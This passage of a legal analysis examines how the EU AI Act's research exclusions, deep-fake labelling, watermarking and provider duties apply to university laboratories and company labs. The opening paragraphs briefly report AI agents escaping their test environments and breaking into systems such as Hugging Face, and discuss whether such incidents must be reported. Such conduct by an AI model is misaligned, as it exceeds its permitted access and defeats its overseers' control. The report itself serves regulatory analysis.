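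The official's answer is hard to derive from the text. Placing a system on the market requires supplying it to someone, which is a different test from whether it affects the market, and nobody supplied the escaped agents to anyone. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either, since it concerns testing a system for its intended purpose, and the companies did not intend the break-ins.

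One of the Commission's two better arguments is that once a model is on the market, its provider must answer for how it managed risks during development, so a failure in testing can become a breach later. This reconciles the official's restraint with the long life cycle, but it doesn't apply to a model the company never releases.

The other argument is that internal use can count as release. Pistillo notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But under Recital 97, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

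If an image company trains an unreleased model only to compare two training methods, the limit in recital 97 probably protects it. But if the company uses that model to generate millions of pictures for training its public generator, the model is arguably essential to a product. The company might then need a copyright policy and a public training summary for the unreleased model. On this reading, the summary would have the odd effect of revealing that a secret model exists.

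Despite the disagreement, the Commission's first requests for information cover, among other things, whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Soares says the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape in May. But Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that although the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, it may not require companies to report future ones. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

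### Scientific research, private laboratories and the border between the exclusions

The readings differ most clearly on three points that the text leaves open.

| | Research is outside the Act | Academic work often falls under it | Companies may misuse the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "scientific research" | Any genuine study, including its output | The inquiry itself, perhaps without uploads and demonstrations | Controlled work that does not aim at a product |
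| Private laboratories | Can qualify, since the text does not mention who does the research | A borderline case, with some room for science | Rarely qualify, because their results feed into products |
| Border between 2(6) and 2(8) | Matters little, since both exclude research | 2(6) is for science, 2(8) for product-oriented research | 2(6) is for systems in use for research, 2(8) for work on a system before any use |

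Some writers use the GDPR instead of REACH to define scientific research. Under recital 159 of the GDPR, the term should have a broad meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Applying this definition to the AI Act would make nearly all of a company's development work scientific, and the legislators' separate treatment of product-oriented research would become largely redundant. The purpose of the research is therefore the better criterion, and REACH's limit on scale should apply only to chemicals.

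A private laboratory can meet that criterion. Wernick and Meding cite commentators who accept that work at a unit such as Google Health could count as scientific research in some circumstances. The copyright directive, by contrast, limits its stronger mining exception to certain kinds of organisation. A company team that trains a small generator to find out why image models memorise pictures, and publishes the answer, can plausibly rely on Article 2(6), though it can't use the copyright exception for research organisations. A university team that builds a generator for sale can't plausibly rely on Article 2(6), though it could use the copyright exception.

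Many company projects will be hard to classify because the same experiment produces both a paper and a product improvement. In these cases, a regulator should ask whether the company used that particular system for a product. A paper by the same team would not make the system purely scientific.

Commentators disagree on what each exclusion is for. Wernick and Meding treat Article 2(8) as the rule for product-oriented research, while Bizzaro and Napolitano treat it as the general rule and Article 2(6) as a stricter one for science. Pistillo distinguishes the two by time and by what people do with the system. The wording supports Pistillo's reading and, in part, Bizzaro and Napolitano's. Article 2(8) covers "any research", and recital 25 protects scientific work before release and then does the same for product-oriented work. Both kinds of developer can therefore use Article 2(8) until they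 deploy the system.

The uncomfortable result is that a company can rely on Article 2(8) through two years of testing, as long as its staff do not use the generator for other work, but a psychologist who finishes a generator in a month and uses it for experiments must rely on Article 2(6) and meet all its conditions. It's also unclear when testing ends. Pistillo notes that Article 2(8) might cover every stage of development, from planning to fine-tuning, or only some of them.

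### Ready-made tools and release

Whichever reading a court adopts, the Act very probably does not cover a system that a university builds for one study, runs on its own computers and then deletes. The readings differ in two common situations, when researchers use a generator that somebody else built and when they share their own with other people.

A commercial generator was not "specifically developed" for research, so under recital 25 it remains subject to the Act when researchers use it. The readings by Pistillo and by Wernick and Meding lead to the same result. The broad reading relies on the passage on output in the Commission's guidelines, which mentions deep fakes used in scientific research without repeating that the system must be purpose-built. For general-purpose models, supporters can also cite recital 109, under which people who "develop or use" a model for scientific research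 need not comply. Pistillo answers that a recital cannot override an article.

Mixed cases are harder still, such as when the psychologists write their own experiment software around a commercial image model. Pistillo suggests the software might qualify for the exclusion even though the model inside it does not, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models".

The broad reading treats publishing a system as part of science, and the Commission's talking system gives it some support. People who worry about misuse would rather have the duties begin at release, whoever releases the system. Pistillo cites Hacker and colleagues, legal scholars who argued in 2023 that a system released to the public probably no longer has research as its sole purpose, because anyone can use it for anything. Wernick and Meding fear that the law already requires roughly this, so they want an express freedom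 to publish. Their proposed notice for research publications, combined with safeguards against companies, would partly meet both concerns, but the Commission or the legislators would have to decide who may use it.

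## Using a commercial generator in a study and publishing the results

Most researchers who need realistic pictures pay for a generator sold to the general public instead of building their own. These products weren't developed specifically for scientific research, so they don't qualify for the research exemption in Article 2(6).

The University of Girona tells researchers in its guidance, *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, that the exemption does not cover tools already on the market, because a tool must be both developed and used solely for research.

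The European Commission's Article 50 guidelines can be read more generously, because they cover output "used in the context of scientific research". This could include any image used in a study, in which case a psychologist could show participants unlabelled faces generated with any commercial tool. But the Commission may mean only the output of systems that researchers built for research.

The narrow reading fits the text better. Article 2(6) already mentions output, so the Commission may just be applying it to deep fakes, and the researchers in the Commission's example develop their talking system themselves. There is a practical argument for the broad reading, because a label would ruin most experiments on whether people notice fakes. Few psychologists could train their own generator, so the exclusion would help hardly any of them on the narrow reading.

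Legal scholars have written little on the question. Wernick and Meding, for instance, expressly leave out researchers who act as deployers.

The sentence in the Commission's guidelines gives a university decent protection against a heavy fine, but it doesn't give researchers a right to leave labels off. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission may amend or withdraw them. National authorities enforce the labelling duty against universities and may disagree with the Commission's interpretation. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, including a participant who felt tricked. But authorities consider negligence when they set a fine, and they would struggle to call a university negligent for following the Commission's published interpretation.

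### Five hundred faces

Suppose a psychology laboratory at an EU university tests how well people can tell generated faces from photographs. It uses a commercial tool to make 500 realistic portraits of people who don't exist, and shows them to participants mixed with 500 photographs of volunteers. It then prints 12 of the generated faces in a paper, deposits all 500 in an open archive, and uses one in a press release and a conference video.

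The company that sells the tool is the provider at every step, and the university is the deployer. This is true even if the psychologist pays for the subscription herself, because she uses it for her job. A student assistant who writes the prompts acts under the university's authority, so the exception for private use doesn't apply. The university would also become a provider if it wrote experiment software that called the company's model and generated new faces during each session. It could then rely on the company's machine-readable marks, but it would have to show that they comply with the Act.

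The table follows the Commission's view that a realistic portrait of an invented person can be a deep fake. If a court ruled that a deep fake must resemble an identifiable real person, the faces would need no label at any step.

| Step | Narrow reading: only purpose-built systems are outside the Act | Broad reading: research use of any tool's output is outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the faces | No label yet | No label |
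| Showing them to participants | Label on each face | No label |
| Printing 12 in the paper | Label, unless the context already makes the origin plain | Probably no label |
| Depositing all 500 in an open archive | Label on each picture | Doubtful |
| Press release | Label | Label |
| Conference video | Label | Arguably none for the conference audience, but a label once the video is online |

The laboratory does not need to label the faces while it generates them, because the duty is to inform people when they first see a deep fake, and the researchers already know the faces are artificial.

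The different readings of the Act matter most when a study has participants. If the Act applies, by the time participants see a generated face they must have been told that it is generated. A debriefing at the end of the session comes too late, and a notice at the start that some faces are generated doesn't identify which ones. The Act allows this kind of general notice for evidently artistic or fictional works, but an experiment doesn't easily fit that category.

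Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the laboratory can argue that its pictures aren't deep fakes. A picture is a deep fake only if it would falsely appear authentic to its foreseeable audience, and the Commission takes that audience's expectations into account. If participants know that every face is generated, they aren't misled. This argument works for a study in which people rate how trustworthy generated faces look. It works less well for the recognition study, even if participants know that half the faces are fake, because the experiment makes sense only if some of the fakes pass for photographs.

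Once the experiment is over, the laboratory can label the images with almost no trouble. Reporting results is plausibly part of research, so the broad reading probably covers the paper. Even on the narrow reading, a caption such as "Examples of the AI-generated faces" may be enough, since readers of a paper on generated faces are unlikely to take them for real people. But pictures often circulate without their captions, and the Transparency Code normally expects a label inside the picture. The letters "AI" in the corner of each portrait would be enough. The journal's publisher is not a deployer, because it only distributes what the authors made.

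The archive is a harder case because, although other psychologists may use the faces for research, an open archive also serves advertisers, people who set up fake profiles, and anyone else who finds it. If the licence permits any use, the university can hardly claim that it deposited the faces solely for research. A note in the documentation won't help somebody who finds a single image file on its own.

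One solution is to deposit two versions, a labelled set that anyone can download and an unlabelled set for researchers who register and state their purpose. Registration also narrows the foreseeable audience, because the Commission doesn't expect deployers to assume that the whole public will see content they restrict to subscribers.

A laboratory that later downloads the faces for its own experiment didn't use the AI system or decide how anyone else used it, so on the Commission's definition it is not a deployer and has no duty under Article 50(4) to label the faces. Reusing an old set of fakes is therefore legally safer than generating a new one, which is odd because participants in both experiments may be equally deceived.

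A press release promotes the university, so neither reading exempts it from labelling. A headline such as "This woman does not exist" might keep the portrait from deceiving anyone, but newspapers will foreseeably reuse it under their own headlines. The university should therefore put the label in the image file. It can also make keeping the label a contractual condition of reuse, which the Commission suggests as one way for deployers to keep labels visible when others reuse their content.

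A talk to fellow scientists is closer to research than a press release is, so the broad reading may cover the video while only the conference audience sees it. If the organisers or the university post it online, people who know nothing about the study will find it and may start watching halfway through. The label should then stay on screen for as long as the face is visible.

### Dates, peer review and generated figures

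Academic publishing is slow, so many generated faces in papers from 2027 will date from before 2 August 2026 and need no label. For AI-written text on matters of public interest, the Commission looks at the date of publication instead. If researchers draft such a passage in July 2026 and publish it in 2027, it needs a label unless the exception for reviewed text applies.

Peer review usually brings a paper's text within that exception. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists academic peer review as an example of the required human review, and the journal's publisher normally holds editorial responsibility. The exception does not cover a realistic generated portrait in the same paper, which still needs a label.

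A preprint is posted before peer review, so it can't rely on the referees to qualify for the exception. Its authors would have to arrange a substantive review themselves, and somebody would have to hold editorial responsibility. An author who has AI rewrite the argument after the journal accepts the paper loses the exception.

Most scientific figures, such as a generated cartoon of a cell or a diagram of an experiment, are not deep fakes because they won't pass for photographs. A realistic generated photograph of a laboratory or an animal and a generated microscope image probably are deep fakes, because the definition includes objects and living things. If the journal's own designers generate a realistic cover picture, the publisher is the deployer and must label it.

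A label doesn't make every generated figure acceptable. Authors who present a generated microscope image as an observation have fabricated data, even if the image is labelled.

### Watermarks in stimuli and datasets

The company must mark its output whoever the customer is. The Commission gives the example of a deep fake made for a family Christmas card, which needs no label but must still carry a machine-readable mark. By the same reasoning, the company must mark the 500 faces even if the laboratory's own work is outside the Act.

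Participants are unlikely to notice a watermark designed to be invisible, and the metadata doesn't appear in the picture. Cropping every face to the same size will break the metadata's signature. This is hardly the tampering that signatories of the Transparency Code must forbid, and Article 50 doesn't require deployers to preserve marks, but the laboratory would be wise to keep the original files.

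Marks can cause more trouble when software analyses the pictures. Suppose the laboratory trains a detector of fakes on its 500 generated faces and 500 photographs. If every fake carries a watermark and no photograph does, the detector may learn to recognise the watermark. It would then do very well on the laboratory's own test set but fail on fakes from a generator that adds no mark. This worry is based on reasoning, not measurement, but the laboratory can easily check it by testing the detector on unmarked fakes. Researchers also have free, unlimited access to the detection tools of the Code's signatories, so they can count and report how many of their pictures still contain a mark.

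Watermarks can also pass from training pictures into a new model's output, which researchers call radioactivity. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025), Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues trained one model on watermarked pictures generated by another, then looked for the watermark in the new model's pictures. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, so a detection rate of 1% means that nothing carried over.

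They found that watermarks did not transfer into latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models compress each picture into a smaller code, add noise to the code and learn to remove the noise. One watermark disappeared during compression, and three others survived compression but disappeared during the training with noise. Even 800 rounds of training on a single marked picture left no detectable trace.

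Later results are different. The watermark in *SERUM* (2026) did carry over into latent diffusion models, as the table shows.

| Source | Watermark | Model trained on the marked pictures | Marked pictures found in its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meintz and colleagues | Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and PRC | Latent diffusion | About 1%, which is chance |
| Meintz and colleagues | Tree-Ring | Small diffusion model that works directly on pixels | 80% |
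| Meintz and colleagues | Their own, WIAR | Autoregressive, which builds a picture piece by piece | 29% to 38% |
| *BitMark* (2025) | BitMark | Autoregressive, same architecture as the source model | 99.7% |
| *SERUM* | SERUM | Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a small set of added weights | 52% |
| *SERUM* | SERUM | Stable Diffusion 1.4, with all weights retrained | 77% |
| *SERUM* | SERUM | SANA, another image model, with all weights retrained | 97% |

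*SERUM* may be the first paper to show a mark passing from one latent diffusion model into another. *BitMark* already shows transfer into a latent diffusion model, but from an autoregressive one. *SERUM* describes its result more broadly, as the first demonstration that marks in diffusion images can be radioactive, but Meintz and colleagues had already traced the Tree-Ring mark from Stable Diffusion 2.1 into the model that works on pixels.

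If a laboratory generates 500 pictures with a model trained on unmarked data, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about five of them. With a model trained on watermarked data, it would flag about 260 at the lowest detection rate in *SERUM*. Someone who ran those pictures through the company's detector could conclude that they came from the company's tool, and the researchers could have to explain a watermark they never added.

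That scenario is possible but not proven for ordinary research data. In these experiments, all the training pictures, often tens of thousands, carried the mark. In a dataset of 100,000 faces that included the laboratory's 500, only 0.5% would be marked. The experiments also used research watermarks, not SynthID, Google's widely used mark. They measured whether a mark is detectable afterwards, so they don't show that it makes the new model worse. For now, it is sensible to record which pictures in a dataset came from which generator and when.

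### Ethics committees and real faces

Even if the exclusion is read broadly, research ethics and data protection law still apply, as the Commission expressly says. An ethics committee will therefore review the recognition study whether or not Article 50 applies to it.

Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which many psychologists outside the United States also know, researchers may deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no workable alternative exists. They must not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably at the end of the session, and let participants withdraw their data.

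The code accepts a temporary false belief that researchers correct later, whereas Article 50 aims to prevent the belief from forming. Later correction is adequate for invented faces, since somebody who mistook a portrait for a photograph loses nothing by learning the truth an hour later. It is weaker protection when a deep fake accuses a real person, because a debriefing may not undo the harm. In the experiments on fake confessions and accusations, many people continued to rely on a video after a warning that it was fake. Those experiments used fictional culprits, and an ethics committee has good reason to insist on that.

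The 500 photographs of volunteers are personal data if the people in them are recognisable, and the university then needs a legal basis to store, show and publish them. Consent to appear in an experiment doesn't cover publication in an open archive. This is one reason laboratories like generated faces, which they can usually share without asking anyone for consent.

The advantage shrinks if the laboratory bases its fakes on real people, for example by uploading volunteers' photographs and asking the tool to age them. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) state that researchers should not give other people's personal data to an external AI service unless those people have consented and the researchers have a clear goal for the data. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that other legal bases may exist. It also advises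 institutions to run their own tools where possible, so that research data stay under their control.

Portraits of invented people can also have this problem, because image models occasionally reproduce a training picture. If the psychologist finds that one of her invented women closely resembles a real woman, she should remove that portrait from the set.

### What research guidelines, funders and journals ask for

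The Commission's non-binding living guidelines (third version, May 2026) ask researchers to disclose substantial use of generative AI. Polishing a text doesn't count as substantial, but using AI as a method does, so the 500 faces belong in the methods section. The Commission suggests giving the tool's name, version and date, explaining how it affected the research and, where relevant, making the prompts and output available.

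The advice on output matters a great deal for images, because other laboratories need the original pictures to repeat the study properly. The same prompt produces a different face each time, and the company may change or withdraw its model before anyone tries to repeat the experiment. Good scientific practice therefore favours putting the pictures in the open archive, but that is where the labelling duty is hardest to avoid. The best compromise is to give registered researchers the unlabelled set, which allows replication without putting 500 unlabelled fakes on the open web.

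Funders are also likely to ask researchers about their use of an image generator in a grant-funded project. The Commission recommends that applicants declare substantial use of generative AI in preparing a proposal and explain its role in the planned research. A funder can make this a binding condition of the grant.

Journals set their own limits, which are often stricter than the Act's. *Nature* announced in June 2023 that it would not publish images or video made with generative AI, except in articles specifically about AI. The *Science* journals have required explicit permission from the editors for such images. Elsevier has barred authors from creating or altering figures with generative AI unless this is part of the research design or method, in which case they must describe the process so that others can reproduce it. Publishers revise these policies often, so authors should check the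 current version before submitting.

All three policies are likely to allow the laboratory's generated faces, because the faces are the subject of the study. They are unlikely to allow a generated photograph of a laboratory that only decorates the first page, even if the authors label it clearly. The cartoon of a cell needs no label under Article 50, but it could also breach a general ban on generated images.

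Journals are right to be stricter than the law on this point. Article 50 protects people from mistaking a fake for a recording. Readers of a scientific paper also need to know that a drawing is accurate, and a generator can draw a plausible-looking cell with the wrong parts.

### AI literacy at universities

A university that uses AI systems also has a duty to teach its staff about them. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, they must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomes the change as a pragmatic adjustment in its *EU AI Act* (2026).

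The duty covers staff and other people who operate AI systems on the university's behalf. That includes the student assistant who enters the prompts, but not a student who uses the same tool for her own homework. Measures must take account of what these people already know, the context in which they use the system, and the people it affects. A computer scientist and a press officer therefore need different training. The press officer may need it more because she publishes the face outside a research setting.

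The research exclusion does little to exempt universities from this duty. A laboratory could argue that Article 4 doesn't apply to a generator it built solely for research, but a university also uses commercial AI in teaching, administration and publicity, which still makes it a deployer.

Article 4 doesn't prescribe a course, a test or a certificate. The legislators have told the Commission to publish practical examples and the AI Board to adopt recommendations with common objectives. In the meantime, the living guidelines are a reasonable basis for training. They call on research organisations to train people at every career level, including research managers and support staff, to verify output, protect privacy, deal with bias and respect intellectual property. For staff who work with pictures, a university should also cover the difference between a mark and a label, and when a research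 stimulus becomes publicity.

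## Training, adapting and releasing a research model

A researcher who buys access to a commercial generator is at most a deployer, but a laboratory that trains or adapts its own image or video model can become a provider. The laboratory may then have to mark the output, keep a copyright policy or publish a training summary, depending on what it releases and how.

The duties for a general-purpose model apply only once someone places it on the market commercially, while those for a complete generator apply as soon as someone puts it into service, commercially or not. A laboratory that gives away model weights can therefore argue that its release is non-commercial, a defence largely unavailable to a laboratory that offers a generator on a public website.

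### Training the model in-house

A laboratory has no duties under the Act while it trains and tests a model. Article 2(8) excludes this work, and Article 3(63) separately excludes models used for research or prototyping before release from the definition of general-purpose AI models. Wernick and Meding doubt whether the general exclusions in Article 2 cover general-purpose models, and regard the clause in Article 3(63) as the specific exclusion for them, but the result before release is the same. Copyright law still applies during this period, starting with the first download.

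A university can lose this freedom without giving the model to anyone. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that models used only in-house are out of scope, and the warning applies to universities too. If a university illustrates its paid online courses with the laboratory's generator, it has put the generator into service, so the pictures must be marked as AI-generated. The model inside the generator has arguably been placed on the market as well.

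The laboratory should log its computing hours from the start, because the Commission presumes that an image model trained with more than 10^23 operations is general-purpose. The Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 processor peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that rate. At that speed, training would reach the threshold after about 56,000 processor-hours, or 37 days on 64 H100s. The laboratory should also record dataset versions, crawler names and collection dates, which it would need for a summary of its training data.

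### Sharing it with a project partner

The laboratory might send its model to another university for a joint study. Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering direct use by a research collaborator, and a transfer within a joint project seems unlikely to count as supply on a market.

If a partner museum installs the generator for its visitors, research is no longer the only purpose, and Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the generator has to mark its pictures. The Commission also lists copying a model onto "a customer's own infrastructure" as a way of placing it on the market, and a partner company that pays for the weights looks like a customer.

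When a consortium has a general-purpose model developed and places it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, although the consortium itself can be the provider. A university that coordinates a large project could therefore have to publish a summary of the training data for a model that another member trained on data the university never saw. The consortium agreement should require whoever trains the model to give the coordinator the training records.

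A partner outside the EU can also bring the model back in. If a Canadian partner builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU, the Commission regards the university as the model's provider, unless the university had clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. With that exclusion, the Canadian partner becomes the provider. An EU university will rarely want such a clause, but it may find one in the licence of a model it wants to adapt. Tencent's licence for its open video model HunyuanVideo doesn't apply in the EU, so it doesn't permit a laboratory there to adapt the model.

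### Posting the weights on a public repository

The Commission lists the first upload of a general-purpose model to a public repository, for download in the EU, as one way of placing it on the market. The uploader is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. The Commission makes no exception for universities. But it adds that its examples must be assessed case by case and must fit the Act's definitions, so the upload must still be part of a commercial activity.

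The European Commission's Article 50 guidelines exclude open-source components, including models, from the article as long as they are not an AI system in themselves, "in part or in whole". Open-source weights released on their own therefore need no marking, though the Commission encourages developers to build it into the model.

But a research repository usually holds more than weights. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission repeats the Act's statement that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A script that takes a typed prompt and saves a picture is arguably a simple user interface. The Commission doesn't discuss scripts, but a laboratory can avoid the question by having the script add a watermark. The original Stable Diffusion script did this in 2022, though anyone could edit the code to remove that step.

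Realistic sample pictures on a model's download page can be deep fakes, and the laboratory that generated them is the deployer. Because the page is partly publicity, the laboratory should label them.

### Is a free academic release a commercial activity?

Free supply can still be commercial under the Act. Under the Blue Guide's test of regularity and intention, a doctoral student who uploads weights once, alongside a paper, has a good case that the release isn't commercial. A group that releases a new version every few months and supports industrial users has a weaker case, and a university that offers a free version and sells commercial licences has almost no case.

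Two arguments for counting academic releases as commercial are inconclusive. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, which would be pointless if giving a model away were never commercial. But companies also release free models to support their business, so the exemption has a use even if universities never need it. Wernick and Meding also point out that the definition of a provider includes individuals and public bodies, so a researcher can be one, but this doesn't settle which activities are commercial.

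According to recital 103 of the AI Act, making components available through open repositories isn't in itself monetisation. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, goes further and states that supplying free open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise is not a commercial activity. The AI Act has no equivalent sentence. A court could conclude that "commercial activity" has the same meaning in both laws, or that the legislators left the sentence out of the AI Act on purpose.

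The Commission raised the compute threshold because small research models are not typical of what the Act should cover. This reasoning helps universities a little, so a single release alongside a paper is probably not commercial. But the Commission will base its enforcement on guidelines that list uploads as a way of placing a model on the market and make no exception for universities. A laboratory above the threshold that relies on this argument alone therefore risks becoming the test case. Wernick and Meding object that legal certainty shouldn't depend on a researcher going through the courts.

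### What an open-source licence changes

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or covered by Article 50. A complete open-source image generator therefore has to mark its output like any other.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for the AI Office and information for downstream developers. Providers outside the EU also don't need a representative there. They must all still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The Commission's reason is that open weights don't necessarily reveal what data the provider used or how it complied with copyright law. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

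The licence must let everybody do four things:

- **Obtain the model** without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify users for security reasons if it doesn't discriminate, for example by country.
- **Use it.** The licence may require attribution and may oblige people to share the model on the same terms. It may also restrict particularly dangerous uses, if the limits are proportionate and objective.
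- **Modify it.**
- **Pass it on**, including in modified form.

The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations, and must not monetise the model. Monetisation includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model free, hosting it only on a site with paid advertisements, and requiring users' personal data for anything except security. Optional paid support is allowed.

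A research-only or non-commercial licence does not meet these conditions. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to allow access to a model only for research, because this supports the claim that the model serves no other purpose. If uploading a general-purpose model counts as placing it on the market anyway, a laboratory that follows this advice has all four duties in Article 53(1). Under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, it would have only two of those duties, but it could no longer say that the model is for research alone.

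Below the threshold, a laboratory normally has no Article 53 duties and can follow the advice without disadvantage. Above it, the permissive licence looks like the better choice, because it is hard to maintain that a file anyone can download has research as its "sole purpose".

### Adapting an open video model

Most laboratories fine-tune somebody else's large model, continuing its training on their own data, rather than train one from scratch. The Commission regards those who modify a general-purpose model as providers of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it considers whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick notes that this was a fixed threshold in the draft guidelines, which the Commission softened to an "indicative criterion".

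Suppose a laboratory adapts an open video model to produce street scenes in the style of early film. The developer reports 2 million H100-hours of training. On the Commission's assumptions:

2,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.5 = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

A third of this is 1.2 × 10^24. The laboratory fine-tunes on 64 H100s for two weeks, or 21,504 processor-hours:

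21,504 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 3.8 × 10^22 operations

That is about 1% of the original compute, so the laboratory doesn't become the provider of a new model.

If the developer had not published the model's training compute and the laboratory could not estimate it, the Commission would set the limit at a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. The same two weeks of work would then exceed the limit. For a model with systemic risk, the limit would be a third of 10^25.

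| Original model | Limit for the modifier | Time to reach it on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Video model, 2 million H100-hours reported | 1.2 × 10^24 | 434 days |
| Same model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 12 days |
| Model with systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | over 3 years |

People who build on a model can thus take on duties because its developer hasn't disclosed how much compute it used. The laboratory can avoid this without knowing the exact figure if it shows that training the original model took at least about 64,500 H100-hours, three times the laboratory's own compute. For a large video model, the published size of the network and of the training data may be enough to estimate this. The laboratory should also measure what share of its processors' capacity it used, because at 40% its total would be 3.1 × 10^22, just under the limit.

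A laboratory that does exceed the limit needs technical documentation only for its changes, and a copyright policy and training summary only for the new data, here the old film clips. If it releases the result under a qualifying open-source licence, it does not need the technical documentation. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to create no provider duties.

Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a modification can do. Fine-tuning an image model on about two dozen photographs of a politician takes very little compute and can teach the model to draw that politician convincingly. Such fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold, so protection has to come from the labelling rules and other law.

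No such test applies to systems. If the laboratory builds the adapted model into a video generator and offers it under its own name, it must ensure that the videos are marked, however little it changed the model. The two weeks of fine-tuning do not give the laboratory the duties of a model provider, but offering the result through a website very likely means it must ensure that the videos are marked.

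### Hosting a web demo

A model that people use through a web page is a system, so neither an open-source licence nor the rule for bare weights removes the marking duty. The argument about commercial activity is also much weaker here, because putting into service includes supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use. A private visitor who tries the demo for fun is not a deployer, but a designer who uses it at work is, and a laboratory can't expect to keep professional users off an open page. This follows from the definitions, though the Commission hasn't applied them to academic demos.

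The demo may also trigger the duties for the model. Under recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer puts its own system containing the model into service. Taken literally, this applies even if the laboratory never releases the weights and does nothing commercial. The laboratory could object that a recital cannot remove the commercial-activity condition from the Act's definition of placing on the market. It could not claim the open-source relief, because the weights aren't public.

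The research exclusion helps much more if the demo is part of an experiment, like the talking system in the Commission's example, than if its purpose is to publicise a paper. Restricting the demo to registered researchers who log in and setting a closing date would strengthen the laboratory's position.

Since 2 December 2026, the marking duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August 2026. A demo that a doctoral student put online in 2023 and forgot may therefore need to mark its output, and taking it down is often easiest. A laboratory that keeps its demo can use a published watermark with a public decoder, which goes some way towards meeting the duty to make marks detectable.

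The new ban on sexual images deserves more care than the watermark requirement because open-source systems are not exempt from it. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A university whose public demo will undress the person in any photograph a visitor uploads risks a far heavier penalty than it would for a missing watermark.

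### Handing the model to a spin-off

A spin-off that sells a generator under its own name is the provider of that system and must mark its output. The duties for a general-purpose model inside the system are harder to assign. The Commission says that a developer places its model on the market, and is its provider, when it first makes the model available to a downstream company in the EU. A university that licenses its model to the spin-off for a fee or shares fits this description, and would have difficulty arguing that the deal is non-commercial.

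If the spin-off instead commissions the university to develop the model and then releases it under its own name, the spin-off is the provider. The parties should decide which arrangement they want before the handover. A contract can divide the work between them but can't change who the provider is under the Act.

The same analysis applies to the university that trained a model on 100,000 artworks and licensed it to a games company. The licence is a commercial supply, but training a model only on those pictures would almost certainly take far fewer than 10^23 operations. The university would then have no duties under Article 53, and the games company would have to mark its generator's output.

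For a larger model, the copyright policy would be awkward to write because it must deal with opt-outs, which a research organisation may lawfully ignore when it copies for research. The university would have to explain this and report in the training summary that it did not respect opt-outs for the works it copied this way. Rightholders would learn from the summary that a commercial product contains a model trained against their wishes, so the university has good reason to keep the summary accurate.

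### Open science and the harm a model can do

Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, money and legal expertise for duties designed for companies, and that some will stop publishing models. Other scientists would then find it harder to check results and to learn how to make the technology trustworthy. Stakeholders share part of this concern. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, they have asked the Commission to explain how the research exclusions work in practice, especially in pre-clinical research and product development.

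Repositories have been less alarmed. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* describes most of the obligations as documenting work clearly and respecting existing copyright and privacy rules, and calls many of these practices common among open-source developers. The company offers templates for describing models and datasets, and tools that support opt-outs. In August 2025 it published a second guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, with an interactive tool for working out whether someone is a provider and which articles apply. The need for such a tool supports the complaint about uncertainty.

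A Swiss public project and a Polish open collaboration were among the first to publish training summaries, months before most large companies did. Their example shows that open projects can comply, but both were sizeable efforts to build national language models, so it doesn't show that a group of five people could do the same.

The opposing argument is that a deep fake made with a university's weights deceives people just as well as one made with a company's, and that a photographer whose pictures went into the model has the same interest in knowing that they were used. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but people will still have the copies of the weights they downloaded.

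This argument is sound about harm, but it doesn't fit the duties very well. Neither companies nor universities have to mark anything when they upload only model weights, so on deep fakes the argument supports a new duty for everyone rather than a stricter reading of the current rules for laboratories. It works better for the copyright policy and the training summary, because those serve rightholders. The burden of these two duties is also manageable, since a group that used three public datasets can describe them in an afternoon.

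The greatest burden on laboratories is not knowing beforehand whether they are providers. The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty by stating that a one-off release alongside a paper is not a commercial activity. The output of public demos would still need to be marked, so the people most exposed to fakes would lose little protection. Companies might try to publish through friendly universities, so the Commission's statement would have to exclude releases that serve a sponsor's product.

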